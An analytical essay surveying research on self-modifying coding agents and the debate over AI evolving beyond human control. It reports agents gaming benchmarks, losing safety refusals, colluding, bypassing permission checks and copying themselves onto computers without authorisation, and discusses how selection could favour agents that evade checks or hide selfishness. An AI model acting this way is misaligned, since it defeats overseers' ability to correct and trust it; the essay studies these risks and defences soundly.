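The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber once imagined a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, considered such proofs impossible in practice and used tests instead, much as GenProg had done for repairs. Their system starts from one simple coding agent, which consists of a fixed language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing whole files. It then repeats this loop:

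1. The system chooses a parent from an archive of agents. An agent's chances rise with its score and fall with the number of children it already has.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts ten coding tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. On one of the two benchmarks, the best children get a further 140.
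5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Suppose, as a simplification, that an agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score divided by one more than its number of children. An agent that solves 40% of the tasks and has three children gets a weight of 0.10, and one that solves 20% and has no children gets 0.20. The weaker agent is twice as likely to be chosen, so the search keeps exploring lineages with few descendants.

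Two versions in the line that led to the best agent, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A system that kept only improvements would have abandoned that line. The rule for entering the archive resembles Torvalds's rule for the kernel, since every intermediate version has to work but need not be better than the last.

One run took about two weeks and produced 80 new agents. On SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks from open-source Python projects, the score rose from 20% to 50%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A human engineer might have made the same improvements. The agents learned to view a file by line numbers and replace a single passage. They also learned to attempt a task several times and have a model pick the best attempt. Some descendants raised their score without doing the task.

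Two comparisons suggest that the evolutionary parts of the system helped. When the original agent made all the modifications, progress soon tapered off. When the system had no archive and always modified its latest working version, one bad change made later progress harder. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model it had not evolved with, the final agent solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19% for the original agent.

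This system meets Lewontin's conditions much more fully than Linux does. Agents with higher scores tend to leave more offspring, which inherit nearly all their code. Nobody planned the final agent, but the archive records every change, and 80 agents are few enough for people to trace how it came about. The agents could not change their language model or the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. *Hyperagents* (2026) relaxes part of this restriction by letting the system edit the procedure that generates its later modifications.

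### What later systems have reached

Several successors keep the archive but change how the system uses it. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent partly by its descendants (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). It reached 56.7% on 60 SWE-bench tasks (*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, 2026). In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let an agent compare its failures across tasks, or study how an agent from another line handled the same task, before it edits itself. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) reran the original Darwin Gödel Machine with a newer model.

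| System | Language model | Tasks | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine, August 2026 | Qwen3.6-35B | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine, August 2026 | Qwen3.6-35B | Polyglot | 50.8% | 93.3% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, November 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SWE-bench Pro, 60 tasks | 60.0% | 86.7% |

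The agent that the Mendel system evolved on Polyglot scores 96.9% on that benchmark when it runs on a stronger model. But much of the rise in final scores since 2025 comes from better language models. On SWE-bench Verified, the Mendel system's starting score was higher than the original system's final score. Its ten-point gain is six more tasks out of 60, and luck can easily move a score by five points on a test that small.

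The rerun also shows that evolution can improve agents on the tasks used to select them without improving them on others. In 2025, the agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, double the original agent's 14.2%. In 2026, the agents gained 26.7 points on the tasks used for selection, but their scores on two other benchmarks fell by about a point. One possible reason is that the newer model already made good use of the simple starting agent, which left fewer general improvements to find.

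Ren and colleagues compared this with a method closer to design. A model proposes seven improvements and builds each one separately, then reads the seven versions and combines the ideas that fit together. No version attempts a benchmark task until evolution is over. This method reached 85.6% on SWE-bench Pro, about a point less than the Darwin Gödel Machine, and gained 9.3 and 5.3 points on the other benchmarks. It took 4.9 hours instead of 43.

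It still needed minimal selection, in the form of simple automatic checks that rejected any version that would not run or had lost a required function. Without these checks, the average score over the three benchmarks fell to 52%, below the agent's starting score of 62.7%.

### Four ways to lose safety

Better scores on coding tasks do not show whether an agent still refuses to write malicious software. Shao and colleagues coined the term *misevolution* for self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways, usually without an attacker. They looked for it in each of the four parts.

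To study changes to the model itself, the researchers tested systems that train on problems they set themselves, built on Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters and on Llama 3.1 70B. All of them gave fewer safe answers after this training, even when the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. The decline was gradual in two 7-billion-parameter models that the researchers tested every ten training steps. After training, an agent for operating a computer carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and stopped avoiding phishing sites. However, some of the Qwen models were base models, which developers have not yet trained to behave as assistants, so they had less safety training to lose.

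The clearest figures come from tests of two agents, one whose memory evolved and one whose workflow evolved. The researchers asked each agent for harmful programs before and after it had evolved on ordinary coding tasks. They then gave each a short instruction, telling the first to treat its memories as references, not rules, and the second to consider safety when choosing an answer.

| Part that changed | Agent and model | Measure | Before | After | With the instruction |
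|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | SE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B | Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | SE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B | Attacks that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | AFlow, Qwen2.5-72B | Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | AFlow, Qwen2.5-72B | Attacks that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

SE-Agent had spent three rounds distilling strategies from its own work on SWE-bench. Adding these strategies to its prompt reduced refusals much more than it increased successful attacks, because in many attempts the agent neither refused nor succeeded. The comparison was with an agent that had no such strategies in its prompt, so any long text about coding might have produced part of the effect.

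The workflow result can be explained by how the agent chose its answers. After 20 rounds of optimisation, it answered each request three times and tended to choose the most detailed answer. A refusal is rarely the most detailed, so the agent would usually refuse only when all three answers were refusals. If a single attempt is a refusal 36.3% of the time, three independent attempts are all refusals 4.8% of the time (0.363³), which is close to the observed 5.6%. Three answers from one model are unlikely to be fully independent, but the calculation shows how a harmless-looking step can remove most refusals without changing the model.

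A different memory experiment used 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The researchers gave seven models a record in which a shortcut had repeatedly earned good feedback. In one case, a medical agent with such a record told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the shortcut against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases, and never did so without the record. Because the researchers wrote the records, the experiment measures how models react to misleading experience, not how often they would collect it. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, an agent collected such experience by itself. It behaved safely until it granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. Its safety then collapsed.

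The results on tools are harder to interpret. In each of 25 cases, an agent received a harmless request that might lead it to write a tool, such as one for unpacking an archive, and then a similar request with a trap, such as an archive that could overwrite system files. The eight models acted unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. (The paper's introduction says "over 76%", which was roughly the rate for the worst model, GPT-4o.) There is no earlier rate to compare this with, and a programmer in a hurry might well write the same vulnerable tool. The researchers also offered agents 371 pieces of software containing hidden malicious code, and the best of six models rejected only 7.3% of them. That is a serious weakness, but exploiting it requires an attacker, so it is not misevolution in the strict sense.

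Two later papers address some of these doubts. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) followed agents in a simulated household and on the web as they filled their memories from harmless tasks only. Attacks soon succeeded more often, and no model returned to its original level of safety. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired each evolving assistant with a copy that did not evolve. Both worked with a fictional user's files, including emails, health records and finances. An assistant might learn to combine these records to prepare for a medical appointment, then receive a request from an employer who should see very little of them. The evolving assistants generally completed more tasks but failed safety tests that their copies passed.

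However, Das and colleagues had searched for such failures. They started from tests that the unchanged copy had passed and revised the tasks up to five times to find ones that only the evolving assistant failed. Their results are good evidence that an agent's earlier updates can cause later harm, but not of how often this happens in ordinary use.

### The alignment tipping experiments

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that an agent can stop behaving well after release, once it learns from experience that breaking the rules is rewarded.

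In their first experiment, an agent could solve a mathematics problem with a coding tool and lose 0.7 units, or by reasoning alone and lose 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Because using the tool loses an extra 0.5 units, it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 42 percentage points on an easy problem (0.5/1.2) or 10 points on a hard one (0.5/5). Skipping the tool on easy problems makes sense, and the researchers wanted to know whether agents would carry the habit over to hard ones.

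They tested GPT-4.1-mini and three versions of Qwen3-4B. Two of those versions had been trained further to use the tool, with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and GRPO, which learns from numerical rewards. The table gives results on hard problems before the models worked on any easy ones and after five rounds.

| Model | Tool use before | Tool use after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
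|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

All four models used the tool less and got more hard problems wrong, and the effects of the extra training did not last. But the figures show a gradual decline more than a tipping point. Han and colleagues place the sharpest drop in the Qwen models' tool use between rounds 2 and 3, but their table puts it between rounds 1 and 2 for two versions and before round 1 for the third. Calling this a loss of alignment is also a stretch, because an agent that fails to use a calculator is making a mistake, not working against anyone.

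The second experiment tested behavior closer to misconduct, with eight copies of Qwen3-8B repeatedly choosing whether to collude. Colluders gained 20% of their capital if enough agents colluded and lost 20% if too few did, while the other agents' capital stayed the same. When four colluders were enough, training against collusion cut the initial collusion rate from 76.8% to 57.1% with DPO and 35.7% with GRPO, but the rate rose again over three rounds. In one run, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When success required six or eight colluders, early attempts failed and collusion often fell almost to zero. Experience therefore weakened or reinforced the training, depending on whether the environment rewarded collusion.

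In a third experiment, groups of agents bargained over a number that one side wanted to raise and the other to lower. Over six rounds, the untrained Qwen model and GPT-4.1-mini increasingly proposed changes against their own side's interest. The Qwen model trained with DPO kept to its role in all six rounds. This result counts against the paper's general conclusion that alignment training gives little protection.

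Han and colleagues found that small models changed their choices over three to six rounds because the prompt included the results of earlier rounds. They inferred that alignment in deployed agents is fragile and erodes with experience. The models themselves did not change during the rounds, and deleting the history would have restored their original behaviour. Lin and colleagues count agents as self-evolving only if their changes outlast the session, so these agents arguably did not qualify. Lin and colleagues nevertheless cite the effect, called alignment tipping, as confirmation that small disturbances "compound into catastrophic misalignment", which is far more than the experiments found.

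### What makes a failure evolutionary

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, explain why storage matters so much. In their example, two coding agents hit on the same way around a permission check. One of them behaves unsafely on that occasion and keeps nothing, so it starts the next task as if this had never happened. With the other agent, the failure can spread:

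1. The agent saves the shortcut as a skill for repairing a certain kind of error. The note may leave out the circumstances in which the agent used it.
2. An evaluator gives the agent a high score, because it checks whether the task is finished and not whether the agent had permission.
3. The agent uses the skill again in later tasks, including ones where the owner would never have allowed it.
4. Developers train a new model on records of the agent's successful work. The model learns the shortcut, and now there is no note to delete.

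Both agents made the same mistake, but the second agent's mistake became evolutionary because the agent stored it, the evaluator selected it, and a successor inherited it.

Selection can make such a shortcut common quite quickly. Suppose agents with the shortcut finish 50% of their tasks and agents without it finish 40%. Suppose also that each generation replaces the last, and that agents produce offspring in proportion to their scores. The ratio of agents with the shortcut to agents without it then grows by a factor of 1.25 each generation. If a tenth of the agents have the shortcut at the start, about half have it after ten generations.

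PHP's memory flaw survived because tests missed it, but it did not make PHP more popular. The permission shortcut, by contrast, raises the score, so selection favours it. An evaluator that also checked permissions would stop the shortcut at step 2, whereas no single change to PHP's tests would have exposed every hidden flaw.

Gong and colleagues list six forms that evolutionary risk can take. An agent's priorities may drift, its errors may build on one another, its memories may become contaminated, its safeguards may weaken, its evaluator may favour the wrong changes, and other systems may inherit its faults. They also name five places to look for these risks: the agent's stored notes and tools, the model's weights, the evaluator and the environment that supplies feedback, the hardware and software everything runs on, and the procedure that produces updates. The paper is conceptual and includes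 no new experiments, so its lists cover where trouble could arise but not how likely it is. Gong and colleagues caution that a newly discovered failure may have been present in earlier versions, and that two descendants with the same fault need not have inherited it.

### Whether agents ever give up a capability

Lin and colleagues argue that once a dangerous tool enters an agent's library and proves useful, it stays there through all later generations. They call this an irreversible capability ratchet. The reasoning is plausible, because an agent scored on finished tasks has no reason to delete anything that helps finish them. Lin and colleagues also tried 40 attacks on Hermes, an open-source framework for self-evolving agents, and every attack left something lasting behind. That is evidence that material planted by an attacker can persist in one framework, but it doesn't show whether useful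 abilities ever disappear.

Other experiments show that self-modifying agents can lose abilities. In a run that Ren and colleagues examined, two of the five updates the agent accepted lowered its score. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) found that average performance could improve while some lines of agents lost much of their ability. In *Self-Evolving Software Agents* (2026), Robol and Giorgini built a prototype that invents its own goals and writes code to pursue them, but they reported that it had trouble passing on what it had learned. The agents in the misevolution experiments lost some of their ability to refuse harmful requests. Agents seem likely to keep their gains in abilities that the score rewards, provided they can inherit those abilities reliably, but their other abilities may decay.

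The more practical objection is that people can go back to an earlier version. Zhang and colleagues kept a full record of code changes partly for this purpose, and anyone can delete a note or a tool. Lin and colleagues reply that changes to a model's weights cannot be rolled back precisely. This is true of removing one lesson while keeping everything the model learned afterwards, but an owner who saved the old weights can restore them exactly.

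If an agent acquires a bad habit in version 20 and someone notices in version 60, rolling the agent back discards 40 versions of improvements, so the owner will be tempted to patch the habit instead. A rollback also doesn't correct other agents that may have borrowed the skill, or models that may have absorbed it by training on the first agent's work. Rollback therefore works well for one agent with one owner, a complete record and someone who notices early. The laboratory systems mostly meet those conditions, but rollback becomes less effective as agents share what they learn.

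### Safeguards at the point of selection

Adding an instruction after SE-Agent and AFlow had declined recovered only 20% to 38% of the loss in the four comparisons above. Extra safety training helped one self-trained model even less, raising its share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Telling agents to assess outside software before adopting it worked best. It raised the best model's refusal rate for malicious samples from 7.3% to 69%, though the model still accepted nearly a third of them.

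It seems better to stop a bad update before the agent stores it. As *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out, success on one task shows that an update is useful, but not that it should be allowed everywhere. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) applies this principle by letting an agent edit only certain named parts of its prompt, while its model and code stay fixed, and by testing each edit for safety and usefulness before accepting it.

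Such tests fail if the harm doesn't show up in what they measure. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to cross a small grid without disturbing sushi on a conveyor belt. Two updates both get the agent across with the same score and number of steps, but with one of them it knocks the sushi aside. A selector that uses only the score and number of steps can't tell the two updates apart, however its thresholds are set.

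They propose a system that looks for an alternative to each candidate update, one that gets the same results but behaves visibly differently. The system runs both from the same starting point and asks a language model which is less safe. It asks twice, with the order reversed, because models can favour whichever option they see first. It stores the update only if the update passes this comparison and some fixed checks. If it finds no alternative, it leaves the agent unchanged. It keeps monitoring the agent and restores the earlier state if the agent later breaks a rule.

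In the grid worlds, the new method cut the share of runs that suffered a loss of safety over ten generations from 30.39% to 0.43%, and no loss remained at the end. The results were weaker for agents handling simulated customer service for shops and airlines. Given a random harmful update and a random harmless one, the judge ranks them wrongly 6% of the time in the grid worlds and 17% in customer service, compared with 24% and 32% without the new method. The grid worlds are an unusually favourable setting. Unlike the environment of an assistant with access to someone's email, they are tiny, their programs are simple enough for the system to search for rivals systematically, and the experimenters know exactly what counts as harm.

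Stricter selection can also make agents reject good updates. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, safeguards halved the share of harmful updates that agents accepted, from 12.4% to 6.2%, where "harmful" seems to mean mainly a loss of ability. But with the safeguards, the agents missed 16.5% of the real improvements, having missed none without them. The checks agreed with later performance on new tasks only about 56% of the time. An owner can't avoid the problem by rejecting every doubtful update, because an agent that refuses to update keeps following the old rules when a task's rules change, as Lehman would have expected of any program in use.

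## The dispute over whether AI systems will evolve out of human control

The owners of the self-modifying agents in those experiments chose the tests and could delete any version. There may be nobody with that power over a large population of AI systems that companies, users and perhaps the systems themselves copy and alter. Müller and colleagues, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, warned in April 2026 that AI capable of Darwinian evolution, which they call evolvable AI, may soon emerge and escape human control. Their critics reply that people still decide which AI systems to copy, much as breeders decide which dogs have puppies.

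### Why selection might favour selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, made the argument that both sides now discuss. It runs as follows:

1. Competition between companies and between countries weakens safety measures, so natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
3. The most influential AI agents will therefore probably be selfish.

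"Selfish" here describes behaviour, regardless of motive. A cuckoo lays its eggs in another bird's nest and leaves that bird to raise the chicks, which spreads the cuckoo's genes and harms the other bird. An AI agent is selfish in the same sense if its behaviour spreads its own code or design in ways that harm people.

Hendrycks argues that AI will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Agents will vary because users adapt them to different tasks. New agents will resemble old ones because developers reuse designs and training data, even when they train a model from scratch. Some agents will spread more than others because people buy or imitate them. Something similar has already happened with web browsers. Users abandoned Internet Explorer while Chrome spread, and Microsoft built a later browser on the same technology as Chrome.

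Selfishness could win through competition. Suppose one company's agent has the rule never to break the law, and a rival's has the rule not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when it won't be detected, so it earns more whenever an undetected crime would be profitable. Other companies then copy it. Being hard to switch off would also help an agent spread. If a company has built one agent into its daily operations and can easily remove another, the first is more likely to survive, even if neither wants to.

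Hendrycks argues that competition already erodes safety. He compares IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which in 1997 followed rules that people could inspect, with language models, some of whose abilities were discovered only after release. This shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, but not that their systems became more selfish. His evidence linking selection to selfishness comes mostly from wild organisms, such as lions that kill other males' cubs. He accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition, but thinks one careful developer could not, because less careful ones would win.

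### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller and colleagues distinguish two ways in which AI could evolve. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control which systems reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. One example they give of an ecosystem scenario is Tierra, a virtual world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites that exploit other programs evolve there, followed by parasites of those parasites, although nobody rewards cheating. Tierra shows what can evolve without human selection, but it does not show whether such programs could spread, because researchers keep it sealed off from other computers.

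AI could become dangerous before it is as intelligent as people. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account of the work from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence. AI systems also use resources that people need, so systems that copy themselves efficiently could do harm without being hostile.

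Müller and colleagues doubt that breeding will stay safe either. Farmers have selected animals for milk or wool, which doesn't affect whether a farmer can control the animal, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may help a system deceive them or escape. The researchers add that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction favours whatever can evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

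Some people expect AI to evolve faster than organisms, partly because it can inherit acquired traits and improve itself by design. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* also raises the possibility that a language model might work out what it needs to survive, find code that does it and add that code to itself, much as bacteria take resistance genes from unrelated bacteria.

Hendrycks goes further and imagines thousands of modifications an hour, with millions or billions of generations in a human lifetime. Those are rates at which a computer can copy and edit files, but selection also requires testing which version is better. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced fewer than six agents a day because each had to attempt coding tasks. Evolution in an open environment would face a similar limit, since a variant needs time to succeed or fail.

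As remedies, Müller and colleagues propose restricting replication, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing the selection pressures so that deception becomes a disadvantage. Above all, they want complete, central human control of AI reproduction, which would be very hard to achieve when anyone can download and modify some capable models. Regulators would also have to know which systems to control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems gives regulators nothing to measure, and propose assessing how far each deployed agent, together with the system around it, can evolve.

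### Dogs, airlines and reactors

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and breeders let some dogs have far more offspring than others. Many breeds have become obedient and unaggressive because people kill dogs that attack them, or don't let those dogs breed.

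They accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He uses a broad meaning, which includes breeding, to argue that AI will evolve, but a narrow one, blind selection, to predict that it will be selfish. Blind selection is what produced the selfish behavior of lions and cuckoos. Hendrycks defends ignoring the difference because it has little theoretical importance in biology. It can reasonably be ignored when asking whether a population evolves, but it matters when predicting what the population will evolve into.

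Boudry and Friederich's alternative builds on Godfrey-Smith's view that processes can be more or less Darwinian. He places each population in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions include how faithfully individuals copy their traits, whether small changes have small effects on success, and how much success depends on an individual's own traits rather than luck. Boudry and Friederich think AI development lies some way from the typical biological case. Companies borrow ideas from their rivals, which mixes the lines of descent. Engineers replace whole components at once, while natural selection mostly accumulates small changes. Most importantly, people with foresight decide which systems to keep, just as a breeder who chooses the parents can produce tame animals even from random variation.

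Borrowing code makes AI evolution less typical but not obviously safer, since Müller and colleagues think it makes that evolution faster. The argument about foresight is stronger. It also gives a clear test of domestication, which is whether people control reproduction. House cats only partly pass, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems passed when Boudry and Friederich wrote, because people decided which ones to build and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing with other models. But Boudry and Friederich don't equate domesticated with safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed lethal AI while keeping full control of its reproduction.

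Boudry and Friederich argue that market competition need not take AI systems out of human control, citing two dangerous technologies that became safer. Airlines compete for passengers who care about crashes, and regulators investigate every accident. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed failures in the airline's security and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths for the energy it produces, although critics once predicted that competition would wear down its safety standards. Competition can favour safety when customers, regulators and courts penalise unsafe companies.

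The comparison depends on people being able to see the danger. People hear about plane crashes, but PHP's users rewarded features for years without being able to see the vulnerabilities. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two other differences. AI has so many uses that regulators may not foresee every way it can fail, and engineers understand the inside of a language model much less well than the inside of a reactor. On the second, they reply that breeders managed without understanding genetics. But they also mention that breeders accidentally produced poisonous potatoes, which people discovered by eating them.

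An AI agent might also recognise what its developers were looking for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich call this objection close to circular, because an agent must already be selfish to have a reason to hide its selfishness. Evolution could produce that selfishness only if the trait grew over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. However, harmful behaviour can spread without a selfish agent. Gong and colleagues describe one example, a shortcut around a permission check.

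### Viruses that never took over

Boudry extended this reply to evolvable AI in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. *PNAS*, which had published the original warning, printed a condensed version in July 2026. Boudry points out that people set the benchmarks that determine which agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine have offspring. He therefore regards it as a breeder's project, although Müller and colleagues see such techniques as moving towards an ecosystem.

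The two sides also disagree about what happens when many people do the selecting. Müller and colleagues argue that anyone can copy and modify an openly released model, and that later users may select for holding people's attention or evading filters, even if the first developer selected for docility. They think this resembles ecology more than farming. Boudry compares it to the thousands of medieval farmers who bred crops without a central plan. He agrees that some people who breed AI systems will have bad intentions, but he attributes the harm they do to human aims rather than blind evolution. He is right about the classification, but if no single person can stop the copying, a population of AI systems could still become dangerous with a human choosing at every step.

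Boudry also denies that more capable systems must be harder to control. Chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to switch off. But a chess program can only choose moves in a game, whereas an agent with command-line access can take actions that affect whether people can switch it off.

Boudry's best-known comparison is between feral AI, meaning AI that reproduces outside human control, and computer viruses, its nearest existing equivalent. He notes that viruses and worms have spread among billions of machines since the 1980s, and that some alter their own code to avoid detection, yet they have not taken over the internet. When a new virus appears, defenders study it and update their protection long before it reaches every computer. Boudry expects a similar arms race with feral AI, in which well-behaved AI systems hunt feral ones.

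This is good evidence that self-copying software doesn't automatically win, but weaker evidence about software that evolves. Boudry and Friederich themselves list most computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection, because they reproduce without a source of variation. Usually a person has to write a virus's new techniques. An AI agent that could write its own wouldn't have that limitation, though its opponents would have AI too.

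Boudry adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely eat all their prey. He admits that humans are an exception, having driven several large mammals to extinction. The exception matters because humans were much cleverer than the animals they wiped out. He replies that feral AI would have to compete with domesticated AI, not just with slower animals. That defence works only if the domesticated systems are roughly as capable as the feral ones and stay under control.

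In their published answer, Müller and colleagues appealed to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty does not justify delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. They repeated their warning that breeders may miss rare failures. They also cited experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which AI systems had broken into computers and made unauthorised copies of themselves there. They acknowledged that evolution did not produce this ability. Self-copying removes one obstacle to an ecosystem scenario, which would also require the copies to vary, pass on their differences and survive for many generations.

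In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm. He blames precaution for opposition to nuclear power that led to more deaths from air pollution, and for the suspension of a useful COVID vaccine. He also denies that language models deceive in the biological sense. A moth with false eyes on its wings has more offspring if it fools birds, but a deployed model's future copies don't depend on whether it fools anyone.

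That reply is less convincing when users decide which models survive. People may keep paying for a model that tells them what they want to hear, and pleasing falsehoods would then help it spread. The biological meaning of deception also matters little to a developer whose model gives a false answer on a safety test. Boudry says that companies retrain models against deception, but they can do this only for deception they detect, so the effect of retraining depends on how much they detect.

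The two sides agree on more than the tone of the exchange suggests. Both regard AI that reproduces and evolves without human control as dangerous, and both think it would be very hard to eradicate because each attempt would favour the variants that survive it. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents and finds it plausible that somebody will eventually release one anyway, by accident or on purpose. He disagrees with the other side about how soon this could happen and whether it would be a catastrophe.

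### How a small advantage spreads

Some simple arithmetic shows what they are disagreeing about. Suppose a few AI agents cut corners, for example by skipping a safety check, and this helps them spread. Let the odds be the number of corner-cutting agents for each honest one. As with the permission shortcut, the odds change by the same factor in every round of copying:

odds after t rounds = starting odds × [w(1 − d)]^t.

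Here w is the number of copies a corner-cutting agent leaves for each copy an honest agent leaves, and d is the share of corner-cutting copies that a check finds and removes. If 1% of agents cut corners at the start, the ratio of corner-cutting to honest agents is 1 to 99. With a 5% advantage (w = 1.05) and no check (d = 0), the ratio becomes about even after 94 rounds, because 1.05⁹⁴ is about 98.

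| Check in each round | Factor per round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05 | Half the population after 94 rounds |
| Removes 4% of corner-cutting copies | 1.008 | Half after 577 rounds |
| Removes 6% of corner-cutting copies | 0.987 | Declines to 0.3% after 94 rounds |
| Removes 6% of corner-cutting and 2% of honest copies | 1.007 | Half after 646 rounds |

The check doesn't have to be very good, but if cutting corners raises an agent's success by 5%, it has to remove more than 4.8% of the corner-cutting copies in every round (1 − 1/1.05). A check that removes fewer only slows their spread. A check that often removes honest agents also restores part of the corner-cutters' advantage. A larger advantage requires a stricter check. If cutting corners raised an agent's success by 25%, the check would have to remove more than 20% of the corner-cutting copies in every round.

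Suppose the 6% check works, but one in a thousand of the corner-cutting agents, or one in 100,000 of all agents, starts with a heritable trick for evading it. The other corner-cutters decline, while the evaders keep their full 5% advantage and reach half the population after about 236 rounds. The check delays this by 142 rounds, which is enough if someone notices the trick and improves the check in that time. Boudry expects defenders to keep up in this arms race, while Müller and colleagues fear that the evaders will adapt faster.

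Much therefore depends on how long a round takes. If each round is a new product release and releases come every three months, 94 rounds take over 23 years, which gives customers and regulators plenty of time to react. If agents copy themselves every hour, 94 rounds take less than four days.

The two sides in effect assume that different people set w and d. In the case that Boudry and Friederich describe, a developer chooses the test that determines w and runs the check that determines d. Customers can also push w below 1, as passengers do when they avoid an unsafe airline. Hendrycks expects competition to keep w above 1, because companies gain from cutting corners and their customers can't see them doing it. In an ecosystem, w depends on what helps a system copy itself, and only outside defenders contribute to d.

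Nobody has measured w and d for the AI systems now in use, so the arithmetic can't settle which case is closer to the truth. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models how human and AI populations affect each other, but its parameters haven't been measured either. It also lists as a limitation that more capable systems might anticipate selection or influence the institutions that evaluate them. In that case the AI would help to set d.

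### Twenty agents in a market

In October, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested part of the argument in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They built populations of 20 agents that all used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same problem, multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other.

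Each agent began with 1,000 units of money and received 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong. The experiment had three versions:

- **Accuracy market:** a wrong answer cost 500 units, and writing was free.
- **Token market:** each token an agent wrote cost one unit, and wrong answers were free.
- **Neutral version:** no money changed hands, and the researchers removed two agents at random in each round.

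In the markets, any agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and was replaced. The language model wrote the new agent's prompt by rewriting that of one of the five most profitable survivors. In the neutral version, the prompt to rewrite was chosen at random. The researchers gave the model no goal except to introduce variation. The agents did not know the payment rule, got no feedback and had no memory, so they couldn't plan to exploit the market. The researchers ran each version ten times.

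| Version | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, even though nobody charged for correct answers or rewarded wrong ones. The model calculates better when it writes out its working, so selection for fewer tokens also removed the ability to get the answer right. Some of the surviving prompts included an instruction not to write a single word, or the phrase "silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from the same one of the original 20.

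The neutral version tests whether prompts would have changed in the same way without selection. Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points in that version. With only ten runs, the rise was not statistically significant, but it suggests that the rewriting model tended to add helpful detail. So perhaps half of the 57-point gain in the accuracy market came from the rewriting rather than the market. The token market is better evidence of selection, because accuracy fell there even though rewriting alone seemed to raise it.

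The payments also explain why selection was so strong. The average agent in the first round lost about 215 units in the accuracy market and 209 in the token market, and at that rate it would go bankrupt in the fifth round. By the last round, the average agent in the accuracy market was gaining about 70 units a question. In the token market it was still losing about 60, so the pressure for shorter answers continued.

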